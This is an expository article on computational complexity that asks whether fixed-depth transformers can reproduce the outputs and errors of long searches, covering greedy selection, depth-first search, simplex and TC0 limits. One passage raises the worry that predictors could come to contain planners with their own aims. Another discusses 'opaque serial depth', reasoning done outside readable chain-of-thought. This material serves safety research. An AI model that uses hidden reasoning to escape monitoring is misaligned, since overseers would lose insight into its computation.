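# Can a fixed-depth network reproduce the outputs and errors of a long search?

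## What does it mean to reproduce the outputs of a search?

A search process examines candidates step by step, with each step depending on earlier results, and returns an answer when it stops. Examples include a chess engine working through lines of play and a person filling in a Sudoku by trial and error. A neural network instead passes numbers through a stack of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the output of the previous layer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it has as many serial stages as the network has layers. In a fixed-depth network, the number of layers does not grow with the length of the input, so the network might have only a hundred layers for a problem that takes the search a million dependent steps.

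A fixed-depth network might emulate a search, meaning that it produces the same outputs with the same probabilities, exactly or to a stated accuracy, by any method. Searches can return wrong answers because they stop early or follow poor rules of thumb. A search's output distribution for a given problem is the set of probabilities with which it returns each possible answer, including the wrong ones. A network that always gives the correct answer is therefore a poor emulator of a search that often errs.

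The question matters particularly for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Language models learn by predicting text, much of it written by people who reasoned before they wrote, and Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting such text can take more ability than producing it. If predicting an agent accurately required the model to run the agent's reasoning internally, then training a good predictor would also unintentionally build a planner, perhaps with the agent's aims. If a shorter computation gives the same outputs, good prediction is much weaker evidence that the model contains a planner.

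### A greedy search on five vertices

A small example illustrates the definitions. A graph is a collection of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. The graph here has five vertices in a row, A to E, with an edge between each vertex and the next. The search goes through the vertices in a given order and accepts each one unless it has already accepted a neighbour. This is the standard greedy algorithm for a maximal independent set. A set of vertices is independent if no edge joins any two of them, and an independent set is maximal if no other vertex can be added while keeping it independent.

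In the order A, B, C, D, E, the pass accepts A, rejects B, accepts C, rejects D and accepts E. In the order B, D, A, C, E, it accepts B and D and must then reject the other three. If the aim is to find the largest independent set, {B, D} is a mistake, because {A, C, E} is larger. The pass makes this mistake even though it applies its rule correctly at every step, because it never revises an earlier choice.

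When the problem specifies the order of the vertices, the search always returns the same set. If the search shuffles the vertices first, the result can vary. Of the 120 possible orders, 56 lead to {A, C, E}, 24 to {B, D}, 20 to {A, D} and 20 to {B, E}. The shuffled search therefore finds the largest set about 47% of the time, and an emulator would have to match the frequency of each of the search's three possible mistakes.

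### Four standards of emulation

The strictest standard requires the network to give the same answer as the search on every input, or the same probabilities if the search uses chance. For the toy search, the network would have to return the greedy set for every graph and every order, so one misplaced vertex on one graph would count as failure. Impossibility results about parallel computation mostly concern this standard, which makes them narrower than they sound. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many important problems need long serial computation, but they concede that a parallel method may still solve most of the instances that occur in practice, or come close enough to be useful.

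A looser standard requires a small total variation distance on each problem. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Consider an emulator of the shuffled search that picks each of the four sets with probability 1/4. It returns {A, C, E} 25% of the time, while the search returns it 47% of the time. No event has a larger difference, so the emulator's distance from the search is about 0.22. An emulator that always returns the correct set, {A, C, E}, is at distance 0.53, so by this measure it is a worse emulator than the one that guesses at random.

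Both emulators do conditional sampling, meaning that each is given a problem and produces an answer. In joint sampling, the emulator produces the problem and the answer together, which can be far easier. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of sentences that state the prime factors of a large number. A program can write such sentences by picking two primes and multiplying them. Completing a sentence that already contains the number requires factoring it, which computer scientists often assume to be intractable when the primes are large.

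Training uses a different measure, log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. An emulator's average loss on a search's outputs is lowest when it gives each output the same probability as the search does, and any excess above that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the shuffled search, the minimum is 1.27 (in natural logarithms) and the blind guesser scores 1.39, an excess of 0.11. The perfect solver's loss is infinite because it gives probability zero to answers that the search sometimes gives.

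A small excess loss guarantees a small total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most the square root of half the excess loss, which for the blind guesser gives a bound of 0.24 against a true value of 0.22. But a small total variation distance does not guarantee a small excess loss. If the search gives some answer once in a million runs and an emulator never gives it, the emulator can be within a millionth in total variation and still have infinite log loss. In practice, training loss is also an average over the training data, so if one line in ten thousand records the result of a hard search, a model can do badly on those lines with little effect on its overall loss.

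The least strict standard requires only that a limited tester cannot tell the network's outputs from the search's. Cao and Vempala model the tester as a yes-or-no function that reads some text and the next *k* tokens (words or pieces of words). Its advantage is the difference between how often it says "yes" to real continuations and to generated ones. No tester's advantage can exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions. Their main theorem concerns recurrent networks, which carry a state from one token to the next. Minimising next-token log loss over such networks, at a suitably chosen size, yields a model against which every tester below a given size has only a small advantage. The required network size grows polynomially with *k*, but the number of update steps their bound allows grows faster than exponentially, so the theorem does not cover a network of fixed depth.

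A weak tester can catch more errors when it sees more of the answer. If it sees the whole greedy set, it can check in parallel that each vertex is in the set exactly when none of its earlier neighbours is. If the emulator reveals only whether the last vertex is in the set, the tester can't do this check and may have to run the greedy pass itself.

### Serial depth and total work

The total work of a computation is the number of operations in it. Its serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the previous one. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with Sudoku. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy puzzles, because a solver can fill many of their blanks independently, while each blank in the hard puzzle depends on others.

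Much of the greedy pass can often be done in parallel. Blelloch, Fineman and Shun (2012), in *Greedy Sequential Maximal Independent Set and Matching are Parallel on Average*, run it in rounds. Each round accepts every vertex that has no remaining neighbour earlier in the order, then deletes those vertices and their neighbours. This always produces the same set as processing the vertices one at a time. On the five-vertex row, the order A, B, C, D, E takes three rounds and the order B, D, A, C, E takes one. A row of a thousand vertices takes 500 rounds when ordered from end to end, but Blelloch and colleagues proved that for any graph, a random order almost always needs a number of rounds at most proportional to the square of the logarithm of the number of vertices.

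Even 500 rounds is more than the long row requires. When the pass goes through the row in order from one end to the other, it accepts exactly the vertices in odd positions, so we can tell that vertex 1,000 is rejected without running any rounds. For emulation, the relevant chain is the shortest one among all methods of reasonable size that give the same answer, even if the search's own chain is much longer.

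*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a circuit as a loop-free diagram of simple operations, called gates, joined by wires. The circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to an output. If each gate has its own processor, running time is proportional to depth. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a circuit can do them in a depth of ten by adding pairs of numbers, then pairs of sums, and so on.

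The restriction to reasonable size matters because a large enough lookup table can replace any computation. A table for the greedy pass that covers every graph and every order on five labelled vertices has 122,880 entries, which is easy to store, but for twenty vertices it has more than 10^75, which is too many to store.

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes according to the circuits or computers that solve them:

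- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, each taking any number of inputs. (Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.) Adding two numbers is within reach of such circuits. Deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones is not.
- TC0 allows majority gates as well, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Circuits of this kind can count, multiply and sort. Researchers who study neural networks often read TC0 as the class of "efficiently parallelizable" problems, according to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025).
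- NC contains the problems that polynomially many parallel processors solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning time bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input length.
- P contains everything that an ordinary sequential computer solves in polynomial time.

Each class contains the ones listed before it. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel method for it would yield one for every problem in P. Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists and that NC is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it. According to *Fast Local Computation Algorithms* (2011), the complexity theorist Stephen Cook showed that it is P-complete to decide whether the toy search's greedy pass accepts the last vertex of an arbitrary graph.

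### The depth of a transformer

Today's language models are mostly transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, in which every position in the text gathers information from earlier positions, and a small network that then processes each position separately. Both consist mainly of sums and products that can run side by side. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the depth of a standard forward pass as roughly

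L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the network and S the length of the text in tokens, with both logarithms rounded up. For 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 4,920. A text 1,024 times longer raises it only to 5,520. The logarithms appear because the gates in this count take two inputs each, so that long sums need a tree of additions. With the many-input gates of TC0 each layer has constant depth, and TC0 contains fixed-precision transformers, a result reported in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

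A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes and reads back before it answers. Each token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, where the next forward pass can build on it, so a thousand tokens can multiply the available serial depth by up to a thousand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define opaque serial depth as the longest serial computation that a model can do without passing through readable intermediate text. For an ordinary transformer, that is the depth of one forward pass, however much the model writes. Sheffield and colleagues found no open chain-of-thought model above 17,000 on their version of the measure.

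Some designs avoid this limit. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, and a latent-reasoning model feeds its internal state back in where an ordinary model would feed in words. In both, opaque depth grows with the number of repetitions. Sheffield and colleagues note press reports suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses loops, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A single forward pass in a frontier model still seems to have fixed or nearly fixed depth.

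### Same outputs, different workings

Two procedures are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs with the same probabilities on every input. Algorithmic fidelity also requires them to go through corresponding internal steps. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, makes nearly the same distinction between "weak" and "strong" equivalence. Two procedures are strongly equivalent only if their intermediate states can be matched so that every transition in one has a counterpart in the other. Buller discusses two rules for a computer that give the same output for every number *n*, but one finishes by adding *n* and the other by adding 2*n* − *n*. They are only weakly equivalent, because the machine passes through different states.

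The greedy pass has several behavioural equivalents. The version in rounds returns the same set but can settle B and D at the same time. The table of 122,880 entries returns the same set without examining any candidates. More complex searches can have equivalents too. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) cites the problem of finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network, where a fast algorithm and an exhaustive search give identical results.

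Fidelity comes in degrees, and there may be no exact point at which it begins. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in an earlier paper also titled *When are two algorithms the same?*, argued that no precise relation captures the intuitive idea of "the same algorithm". One of their cases is Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, which exists in a version that divides and a version that subtracts repeatedly. Reasonable people can disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. (Blass and colleagues use "behavioral equivalence" for a much finer relation, which also requires the same internal states and transitions.)

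Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* also draws this distinction for minds. It sets out the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it, and that two systems could differ in that processing even if all their actual and potential behaviour were exactly alike. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of internal units that carried the running answer had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also built a recurrent network and a feed-forward network whose outputs follow exactly the same probabilities at a fixed delay after the input. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell the two apart, but recording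 a single internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

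## Is matching one particular search harder than finding a good answer?

Greedy selection on the five-vertex row can end in any of four maximal independent sets, depending on the vertex order. A program that only has to find a maximal independent set can return whichever is easiest to find, but one that emulates the greedy pass must return the set that the given order produces. For several well-known searches, this extra requirement moves the problem into a much harder complexity class.

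Finding some maximal independent set is easy in parallel. Karp and Wigderson gave the first NC algorithm for it, according to *A Parallel Greedy Algorithm for Maximal b-Matching in Hypergraphs* (2026). A randomised method by Luby almost always finishes in O(log n) rounds on a graph with n vertices. In each round, it shuffles the remaining vertices, accepts every vertex that comes before all its neighbours, and deletes the accepted vertices and their neighbours. The parallel greedy pass of Blelloch and colleagues works the same way but keeps one order throughout.

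That small change affects the output distribution. On the five-vertex row, Luby's method returns {B, D} in one run in six, while the shuffled greedy search returns it in one run in five. The total variation distance between their output distributions is about 0.04. If the problem specifies the order, the mismatch is worse, because Luby's method doesn't use that order.

With a specified order, an emulator faces the problem that Cook proved P-complete in 1985. (Strictly, Cook's theorem is about maximal cliques, which are sets of vertices that all share edges with one another. Swapping edges and non-edges turns one problem into the other.)

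### Building a circuit out of a greedy pass

The idea behind the theorem is that a vertex can act as a NOR gate, with "accepted" meaning 1 and "rejected" meaning 0. The pass accepts a vertex exactly when it has accepted none of that vertex's earlier neighbours, just as a NOR gate outputs 1 exactly when none of its inputs is 1. NOR gates are enough to build any circuit, because NOT is a NOR gate with a single input, and *x* AND *y* is the NOR of NOT *x* and NOT *y*.

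Take the circuit for *x* AND *y*, with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. Gate G1 computes NOT *x*, gate G2 computes NOT *y*, and gate G3 computes the NOR of G1 and G2. The graph has one vertex for each input and each gate, plus an extra vertex S at the start of the order. Each gate has an edge to each of its inputs, and each input with the value 0 has an edge to S. In the order S, *x*, *y*, G1, G2, G3, the pass goes like this:

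1. It accepts S, which has no earlier neighbours.
2. It accepts *x* for the same reason, so *x* has the value 1.
3. It rejects *y* because of the edge to S, so *y* has the value 0.
4. It rejects G1 because it has accepted *x*.
5. It accepts G2, whose only earlier neighbour, *y*, is not in the set.
6. It rejects G3 because it has accepted G2.

The pass rejects the last vertex, which is correct because 1 AND 0 is 0. If *y* were 1, the graph would have no edge between S and *y*. The pass would then accept *y*, reject G2 and accept G3.

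The same construction turns any circuit into a graph with an order, and a parallel machine can write all the edges at once. Evaluating an arbitrary circuit is P-complete, because polynomial-size circuits can reproduce any polynomial-time computation. A fast parallel method for the greedy pass would therefore put all of P inside NC.

The graph is a row of six vertices: S, *y*, G2, G3, G1, *x*. The pass returns {S, *x*, G2}, but {*y*, G3, *x*} is also a maximal independent set, and it contains G3, so it would give the wrong value for the circuit. A method that may return either set doesn't have to evaluate the circuit, which is why the easier problem of finding any maximal independent set can be in NC. Blelloch and colleagues report that even approximating the size of the greedy set is P-complete, so asking for less detail about that set doesn't necessarily make the problem easier.

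### Depth-first search

Depth-first search explores a graph by moving to an unvisited neighbour if there is one, and otherwise backing up to the previous vertex. The edges it follows to new vertices form a tree. If the vertices are numbered and the search always picks the lowest-numbered unvisited neighbour, it produces one particular tree, the lexicographically first. John Reif showed in the 1980s that finding the order in which this search visits the vertices is P-complete. Chauhan, Datta and Praveen (2025) explain in *Parallel Complexity of Depth-First-Search and Maximal path* that this means no parallel algorithm can mimic the familiar recursive search unless all of P is parallelisable.

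Any tree that reaches every vertex counts as a depth-first tree if each edge outside it joins two vertices on the same branch, so an algorithm can build one without following the search step by step. *A Random NC Algorithm for Depth First Search* (Aggarwal and Anderson, 1987) gives an algorithm that does this for undirected graphs. The algorithm looks for a small number of paths whose removal leaves no connected piece with more than half of the vertices. It starts with each vertex as its own path and joins paths together until only a few are left. It then builds the top of a depth-first tree from these paths and repeats the process on the remaining pieces in parallel. The pieces at least halve in size each time, so the number of levels of recursion grows only with the logarithm of the number of vertices.

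To join the paths, the algorithm must find a minimum-weight perfect matching, which is the lowest-weight set of edges that touches every vertex exactly once. The fast parallel algorithms known for this in 1987 used random numbers. Aggarwal and Anderson noted that their algorithm used randomness only in this step, so an NC algorithm for matching would put depth-first search in NC too.

*Bipartite Matching is in NC* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, June 2026) proved the missing result, that finding a maximum-weight perfect matching is in NC for bipartite graphs whose edge weights are at most polynomial in the size of the graph. In a bipartite graph, the vertices form two groups and every edge runs between the groups.

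The theorem covers the case that Aggarwal and Anderson need, because the graph in which they look for a matching is bipartite and its weights are no larger than the number of vertices. They need a minimum-weight perfect matching and the theorem gives a maximum-weight one, but subtracting every weight from the largest converts the first problem into the second, because all perfect matchings of a graph have the same number of edges. Their algorithm therefore no longer needs randomness, and finding some depth-first tree of an undirected graph is in NC. A related reduction, which Chauhan and colleagues cite, gives the same result for directed graphs. Only a year earlier, Chauhan and colleagues had called a deterministic parallel algorithm for general graphs "an elusive goal".

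Finding a matching in a graph is a problem where a serial procedure has a parallel substitute. The textbook algorithms enlarge a matching one edge at a time. Each step looks for a path between two unmatched vertices in which every second edge already belongs to the matching. In *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC*, Limaye and Husfeldt (2026) call this process inherently sequential because the path available at one step depends on exactly which edges the earlier steps chose.

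The parallel route uses algebra instead. It represents the graph as a square table of zeros and ones, with a row for each vertex in one group, a column for each vertex in the other, and a 1 for each edge. Each nonzero term in the table's determinant corresponds to a perfect matching, but the terms can cancel. With two vertices in each group and all four possible edges, there are two perfect matchings, but the determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. Replacing the ones with random numbers makes cancellation unlikely, and computing determinants is in NC. Chatterjee and colleagues instead add extra columns to the table and replace each 1 with a fixed block of numbers. They proved that the rows of the resulting matrix are linearly independent exactly when the graph has a perfect matching. Kopparty and Saraf (2026) then proved a simpler version of the test in *On the CGGRT Criterion for Detecting Bipartite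 Perfect Matchings in NC*. Their version requires the rank of a matrix with about *n*³ rows and columns, down from about *n*⁵.

This doesn't affect Reif's theorem, because the new algorithm can return a different tree from the one the numbered search finds. Emulating that search still requires solving a P-complete problem. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a looped attention network that reproduced depth-first search correctly on every test graph of 64, 96 and 128 vertices, but the number of loops has to grow with the graph.

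### Searches that can take exponentially many steps

The greedy pass and depth-first search always finish in polynomial time. Some other searches can take exponentially many steps, and predicting where they end can be PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. PSPACE includes all of P, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger.

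Local search is one example. It starts from a candidate solution and moves to a better neighbouring one until no neighbour is better. Suppose the task is to split the vertices of a graph into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a large total weight. Local search can move one vertex at a time to the other group for as long as this raises the total. Papadimitriou, Schäffer and Yannakakis studied such methods in *On the Complexity of Local Search* (1990). Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani explain in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) that, for this problem and several others, finding a stopping point that local search can reach from a given start is PSPACE-complete. But it is easy to check whether a proposed split is a stopping point, reachable from that start or not, by trying to move each vertex.

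Goldberg and colleagues proved similar results about games. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. The Lemke–Howson algorithm finds one for a two-player game by following a path that can be exponentially long. An abstract version of this task uses a graph with 2ⁿ vertices, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. If the end of any line will do, other than the given starting point, it is easy to check a proposed answer by looking at its arrows. Finding the end of the particular line that begins at the starting point is PSPACE-complete, and an endpoint's arrows don't show which line it is on.

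Goldberg and colleagues used this to show that finding any one of the equilibria that Lemke–Howson could return is PSPACE-complete. The same holds for several homotopy methods, which start from a simple game with a known equilibrium and follow that equilibrium as they gradually change the game into the one of interest.

The gap is wider in linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints. Some optimal solution can be found in polynomial time. The simplex method moves between corners of the region allowed by the constraints, improving the objective, and a pivot rule chooses the next corner. George Dantzig's original rule increases the variable that improves the objective fastest per unit. Fearnley and Savani (2014), in *The Complexity of the Simplex Method*, proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a given variable belongs to the solution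 that this rule reaches.

Their proof makes the simplex method simulate a computer. The construction includes a clock that ticks 2ⁿ − 1 times and two copies of a circuit. Between ticks, one copy computes an output from its stored bits while the other stores that output, and they swap roles at each tick. By the end, the method has applied the circuit 2ⁿ times in succession, and the final solution contains one bit of the result.

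This theorem requires a linear program with several optimal solutions. If there is only one, every correct algorithm returns it, so an emulator can use a polynomial-time algorithm that ignores Dantzig's rule. That still doesn't make the answer easy to compute in parallel, since linear programming is P-complete. Fearnley and Savani also proved that it is PSPACE-complete to tell whether a given variable comes into use at any point during the walk, and this result does not require several optimal solutions. So an emulator can match the search's output in polynomial time even in cases where predicting one fact about the search's internal steps is PSPACE-complete.

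Letting a model write out its reasoning is not known to be enough for such searches. A model that writes polynomially many tokens does only a polynomial amount of work, so it could find these endpoints on every input only if P and PSPACE were equal. The obstacle is the amount of work more than its serial depth. With one processor for each of the 2ⁿ vertices in the line problem, a machine could find the vertex one step ahead of each vertex, then two steps ahead, then four, and reach the end of every line after about *n* doublings. But no one can build that many processors for large *n*. Liu and colleagues similarly expect exponential computation to matter more than seriality for problems beyond P.

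These are worst-case results, and the proofs deliberately construct difficult inputs. The simplex method works well in practice, and Fearnley and Savani cite many attempts to explain why, including a proof that it needs only polynomial time on inputs with small random perturbations. A network trained to emulate it on ordinary scheduling problems might never receive an input like the clock.

### Searches that are shallower than they look

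The circuit construction for greedy selection works only because every gate comes after its inputs in the order, and a random order usually breaks this condition. For random orders, Fischer and Noever (2017), in *Tight Analysis of Parallel Randomized Greedy MIS*, improved Blelloch and colleagues' bound on the number of rounds from O(log² n) to O(log n), where n is the number of vertices, and showed that no better general bound is possible.

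Their proof follows what they call dependency paths. A dependency path runs forward through the order and alternates between accepted and rejected vertices, and each rejected vertex comes directly after, on the path, the earliest accepted neighbour that ruled it out. If the longest dependency path has 2*l* + 1 vertices, the parallel pass needs at most *l* + 1 rounds. On a row of a thousand vertices in end-to-end order, the longest path has 999 vertices, which gives the 500 rounds mentioned earlier. A path this long requires many vertices to be in the right places in the order. In a random order, the length of the longest dependency path is almost always at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of vertices.

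Even in an unfavourable order, a long chain of edges need not mean a long computation. In a complete graph every pair of vertices shares an edge, so a chain of edges runs through the whole order, but the greedy pass finishes in one round because the first vertex rules out all the others. Needing few rounds also helps in practice. Blelloch and colleagues measured speed-ups of 14 to 24 times on 32 processors. The number of rounds still grows logarithmically with the size of the graph, so if a fixed-depth network works by running rounds, a large enough graph will need more rounds than the network has layers.

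Game search to a fixed number of plies is even shallower. A ply is one move by one player. A full-width search to four plies considers every sequence of four moves, scores each final position with a fixed formula, and works backwards, taking the best score for the player to move at each point. With 35 legal moves per position, roughly typical for chess, there are about 1.5 million final positions. Their scores don't depend on each other, so a machine with enough processors can compute them all at once. It then finds the best first move in only four rounds of taking maxima or minima.

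The total work of such a search grows exponentially with the number of plies, but its serial depth grows only linearly. If the number of plies is fixed, the number of move sequences is polynomial in the number of legal moves. A constant-depth circuit can find the largest of many numbers by comparing all pairs at the same time. The whole search therefore has constant depth, as long as moves can be generated and positions scored in constant depth. At twenty plies the depth would still be small, but there would be more than 10³⁰ final positions.

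Real chess programs avoid most of this work by alpha–beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the result given what the search has already found. Pruning makes the search more serial, since what it examines next depends on earlier scores. But it returns the same score as the full-width search, and with suitable tie-breaking the same move, so an emulator can ignore the pruning. The exception is a program that stops after a set number of positions, because pruning then affects how far the search gets.

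### What makes a search serial

A search can take exponentially many steps and still be easy to predict. Some pivot rules visit exponentially many corners of Klee and Minty's distorted *d*-dimensional cube. *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory* (Adler, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2014) labels each corner with a string of *d* bits. In order of increasing objective value, the corners follow a Gray code, in which neighbouring strings differ in one bit. Anyone can find corner number *k* directly by writing *k* in binary and replacing each digit after the first with 1 if it differs from the digit to its left, and with 0 otherwise. Counting from zero, corner number 5 of the three-dimensional cube is 111, because 5 is 101 in binary. All the digits can be computed at the same time, however long the walk is.

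Adler and colleagues also proved that the shadow-vertex rule, a standard pivot rule, has a predictable path even though it can take exponentially many steps. The rule blends the given linear program with an easy one and follows the optimal corner as the share of the given program rises from 0 to 1. A corner is on the path exactly when it is optimal for some share in that range, which can be checked without following the path. Adler and colleagues constructed another pivot rule for which deciding whether a corner is on the path is PSPACE-complete.

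The difference comes from the information each search carries forward. The shadow-vertex rule needs to store only how far the blend has progressed. Full-width game search carries nothing from one line of play to another until it combines the scores. The greedy pass carries one bit for every vertex it has considered, and later decisions can combine those bits as logic gates do. The simplex method with Dantzig's rule can also store and rewrite bits, which Fearnley and Savani use to make it run a circuit.

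A search with this much memory becomes hard to emulate when three other conditions hold: the input controls which earlier decisions affect which later ones, as a specified vertex order does; the chain of these decisions gets longer as the problem grows; and the search history affects the answer. A proper Sudoku has exactly one solution, so two solvers that always finish will return the same grid whatever they tried. If both stop after a hundred guesses and return what they have, the grids can differ, and an emulator has to reproduce the effect of the guesses.

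## How much of a search fits into one forward pass, and how firmly is that proved?

The greedy pass is hard to emulate because the input determines how its later decisions combine earlier ones. Whether a transformer can match it in a single forward pass depends on how much serial computation its layers can perform. Complexity theorists have proved an upper limit, the class TC0, for any transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic arithmetic. Showing that a particular search lies beyond that limit usually requires an unproved assumption.

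### Why a forward pass is a shallow circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that TC0 circuits can simulate such a transformer if, on a text of *n* tokens, the vector at each position has at most *c* log *n* bits, where *c* is a constant. A vector of that size can store the location of another token and a few other facts, but not the whole text.

The proof replaces every small operation with a lookup table. A function of *c* log *n* bits has only *n*^*c* possible inputs, so a circuit can compute it with one AND gate for each possible input and one OR gate for each output bit. Each OR gate combines the AND gates for the inputs on which its bit should be 1. With NOT gates at the bottom, the circuit has depth three and polynomial size, however complicated the function is. For 1,024 tokens and 20-bit vectors, a table that takes one vector as input has about a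 million AND gates.

The circuit simulates one transformer layer in five stages:

1. For every pair of positions at once, a table gives the strength with which one attends to the other.
2. Each position adds up its attention strengths.
3. Tables divide each strength by that total and multiply the result by the vector at the other position.
4. Each position adds up these products.
5. A last table combines the sums with the position's old vector and applies the small network that processes each position separately.

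The tables in stages 1, 3 and 5 have depth three each. The sums in stages 2 and 4 run over *n* numbers, which is too many for a table of polynomial size, so the circuit needs majority gates there. With those gates, it can add *n* short numbers in some constant depth *s*. Each layer therefore has depth 9 + 2*s*, and a transformer with *L* layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2*s*)*L*, where the extra 3 is for reading in the tokens. This depth does not depend on the length of the text.

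This circuit is impractical to build, because a table for pairs of 20-bit vectors already needs about a trillion gates. The proof requires only that the circuit exist and have polynomial size.

The theorem doesn't depend on the limit on precision, since Chiang (2024) showed in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* that transformers stay within TC0 even if the number of bits grows as a power of *n*. Much lower precision would be unrealistic, because a network with too few bits can't spread its attention over a long text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, calculate that a common 16-bit format can spread attention evenly over about 10⁸ tokens, and an 8-bit format over only about 2,000.

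### Blank tokens add width

A transformer can do more computation if meaningless symbols, such as a row of dots, follow the input. Each of these symbols, called padding tokens or pause tokens, gives the network another position at which to compute in parallel with the others.

London and Kanade, in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, simulate a circuit by assigning one pause token to each gate and one to each wire. Two transformer layers simulate each layer of gates. The first copies the gates' values onto the wires, and the second sums the wires at each gate and computes the gate's output. With polynomially many pause tokens and logarithmic precision, fixed-depth transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0. They also trained two-layer transformers to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The networks learned the task with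 pause tokens and seemed unable to learn it without them.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) reached the same result through logic in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, for an idealised form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring positions. They write a problem as a formula about positions in the text. If the formula has *k* variables, *n*^*k* blank tokens are enough to give every combination of values its own token, and each layer evaluates one more level of the formula at all these tokens at once. The parallel check of a greedy set needs only two variables, one for a vertex and one for an earlier neighbour.

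Blank tokens help with wide, shallow searches, such as the four-ply chess search, where each line of play could in principle have its own blank token. They don't help with a greedy pass in an unfavourable order, where each decision depends on the one before. To go beyond TC0, the transformer needs more layers or must repeat its existing ones. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that padded transformers reach exactly NC if they can repeat a block of layers a number of times that grows as a fixed power of log *n*.

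### From P-completeness to a limit on networks

The TC0 bound implies that if a fixed-depth transformer could tell, for every graph and every order, whether the greedy pass accepts the last vertex, then every problem in P would be in TC0. The construction with NOR gates turns any problem in P into a question of this kind, and it has constant depth because it can write all the edges at once. TC0 circuits could then simulate the transformer to answer the question, which would give a constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit for the original problem.

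So if TC0 is smaller than P, no fixed-depth transformer matches the greedy pass on all inputs. The same argument applies to numbered depth-first search and any other search whose output is P-complete. It rules out only perfect emulation on inputs of unlimited length, so it allows a network that fails on one graph in a billion.

The argument also assumes one set of weights for all input lengths. If each length may have its own network, with any weights of polynomial size, the matching circuits are "non-uniform", meaning that the circuit for each length can have its own facts built in. Such circuits can solve some problems that no computer program can. Ruling out these networks requires the stronger assumption that some problem in P is outside non-uniform TC0.

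Liu and colleagues extend this reasoning to machine learning in general. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important problems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They define a problem as inherently serial if it lies outside NC, and they conjecture that predicting cellular automata, predicting systems of many moving bodies, sequential decision-making, and answering mathematical questions are all inherently serial. They write that transformers are "provably incapable" of solving these problems in general, but the proof depends on their assumption that NC is smaller than P. They acknowledge that the hypothesis is about worst cases and exact answers.

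Cellular automata show how hard it can be to recognise a serial problem. An automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, which all update together according to their neighbours. In Rule 110, a table of eight entries fixes each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. This rule can simulate any computer, so there should be no general shortcut for predicting it. In Rule 90, a cell turns on if exactly one of its two neighbours is on. Rule 90 looks just as serial when run, but a single comparison can replace 1,024 steps, because a cell is on after those steps exactly when the cells 1,024 places to its left and right started in different states.

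### What a hundred layers can hold

These theorems keep the number of layers constant and let the input grow without limit. A real model might have a hundred layers and be given a problem that fits on a page. For any single input length, a large enough lookup table can contain every answer, so the theorems don't establish a length at which a given network must start to fail.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives some concrete numbers. One of its problems is recognising a regular language, which means deciding whether a machine with a fixed number of internal states accepts a string after reading it once. Reading a string of *n* symbols one at a time takes *n* steps. Each symbol has a fixed effect on the machine's state, so a network can combine the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about log₂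 *n* rounds. A network can use a similar doubling method to determine whether two vertices of a graph are connected.

Under standard conjectures, no fixed-depth transformer can solve either problem for inputs of every length. Yet Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions handle strings of up to 107 symbols and graphs of up to 128 vertices with 32 layers, and strings of up to 440,000 symbols and graphs of up to 2.1 billion vertices with 80 layers. That is about four extra layers each time the string doubles in length, and two each time the graph doubles in size. In their experiments, the depth transformers needed to learn hard regular languages grew closely in line with the theory.

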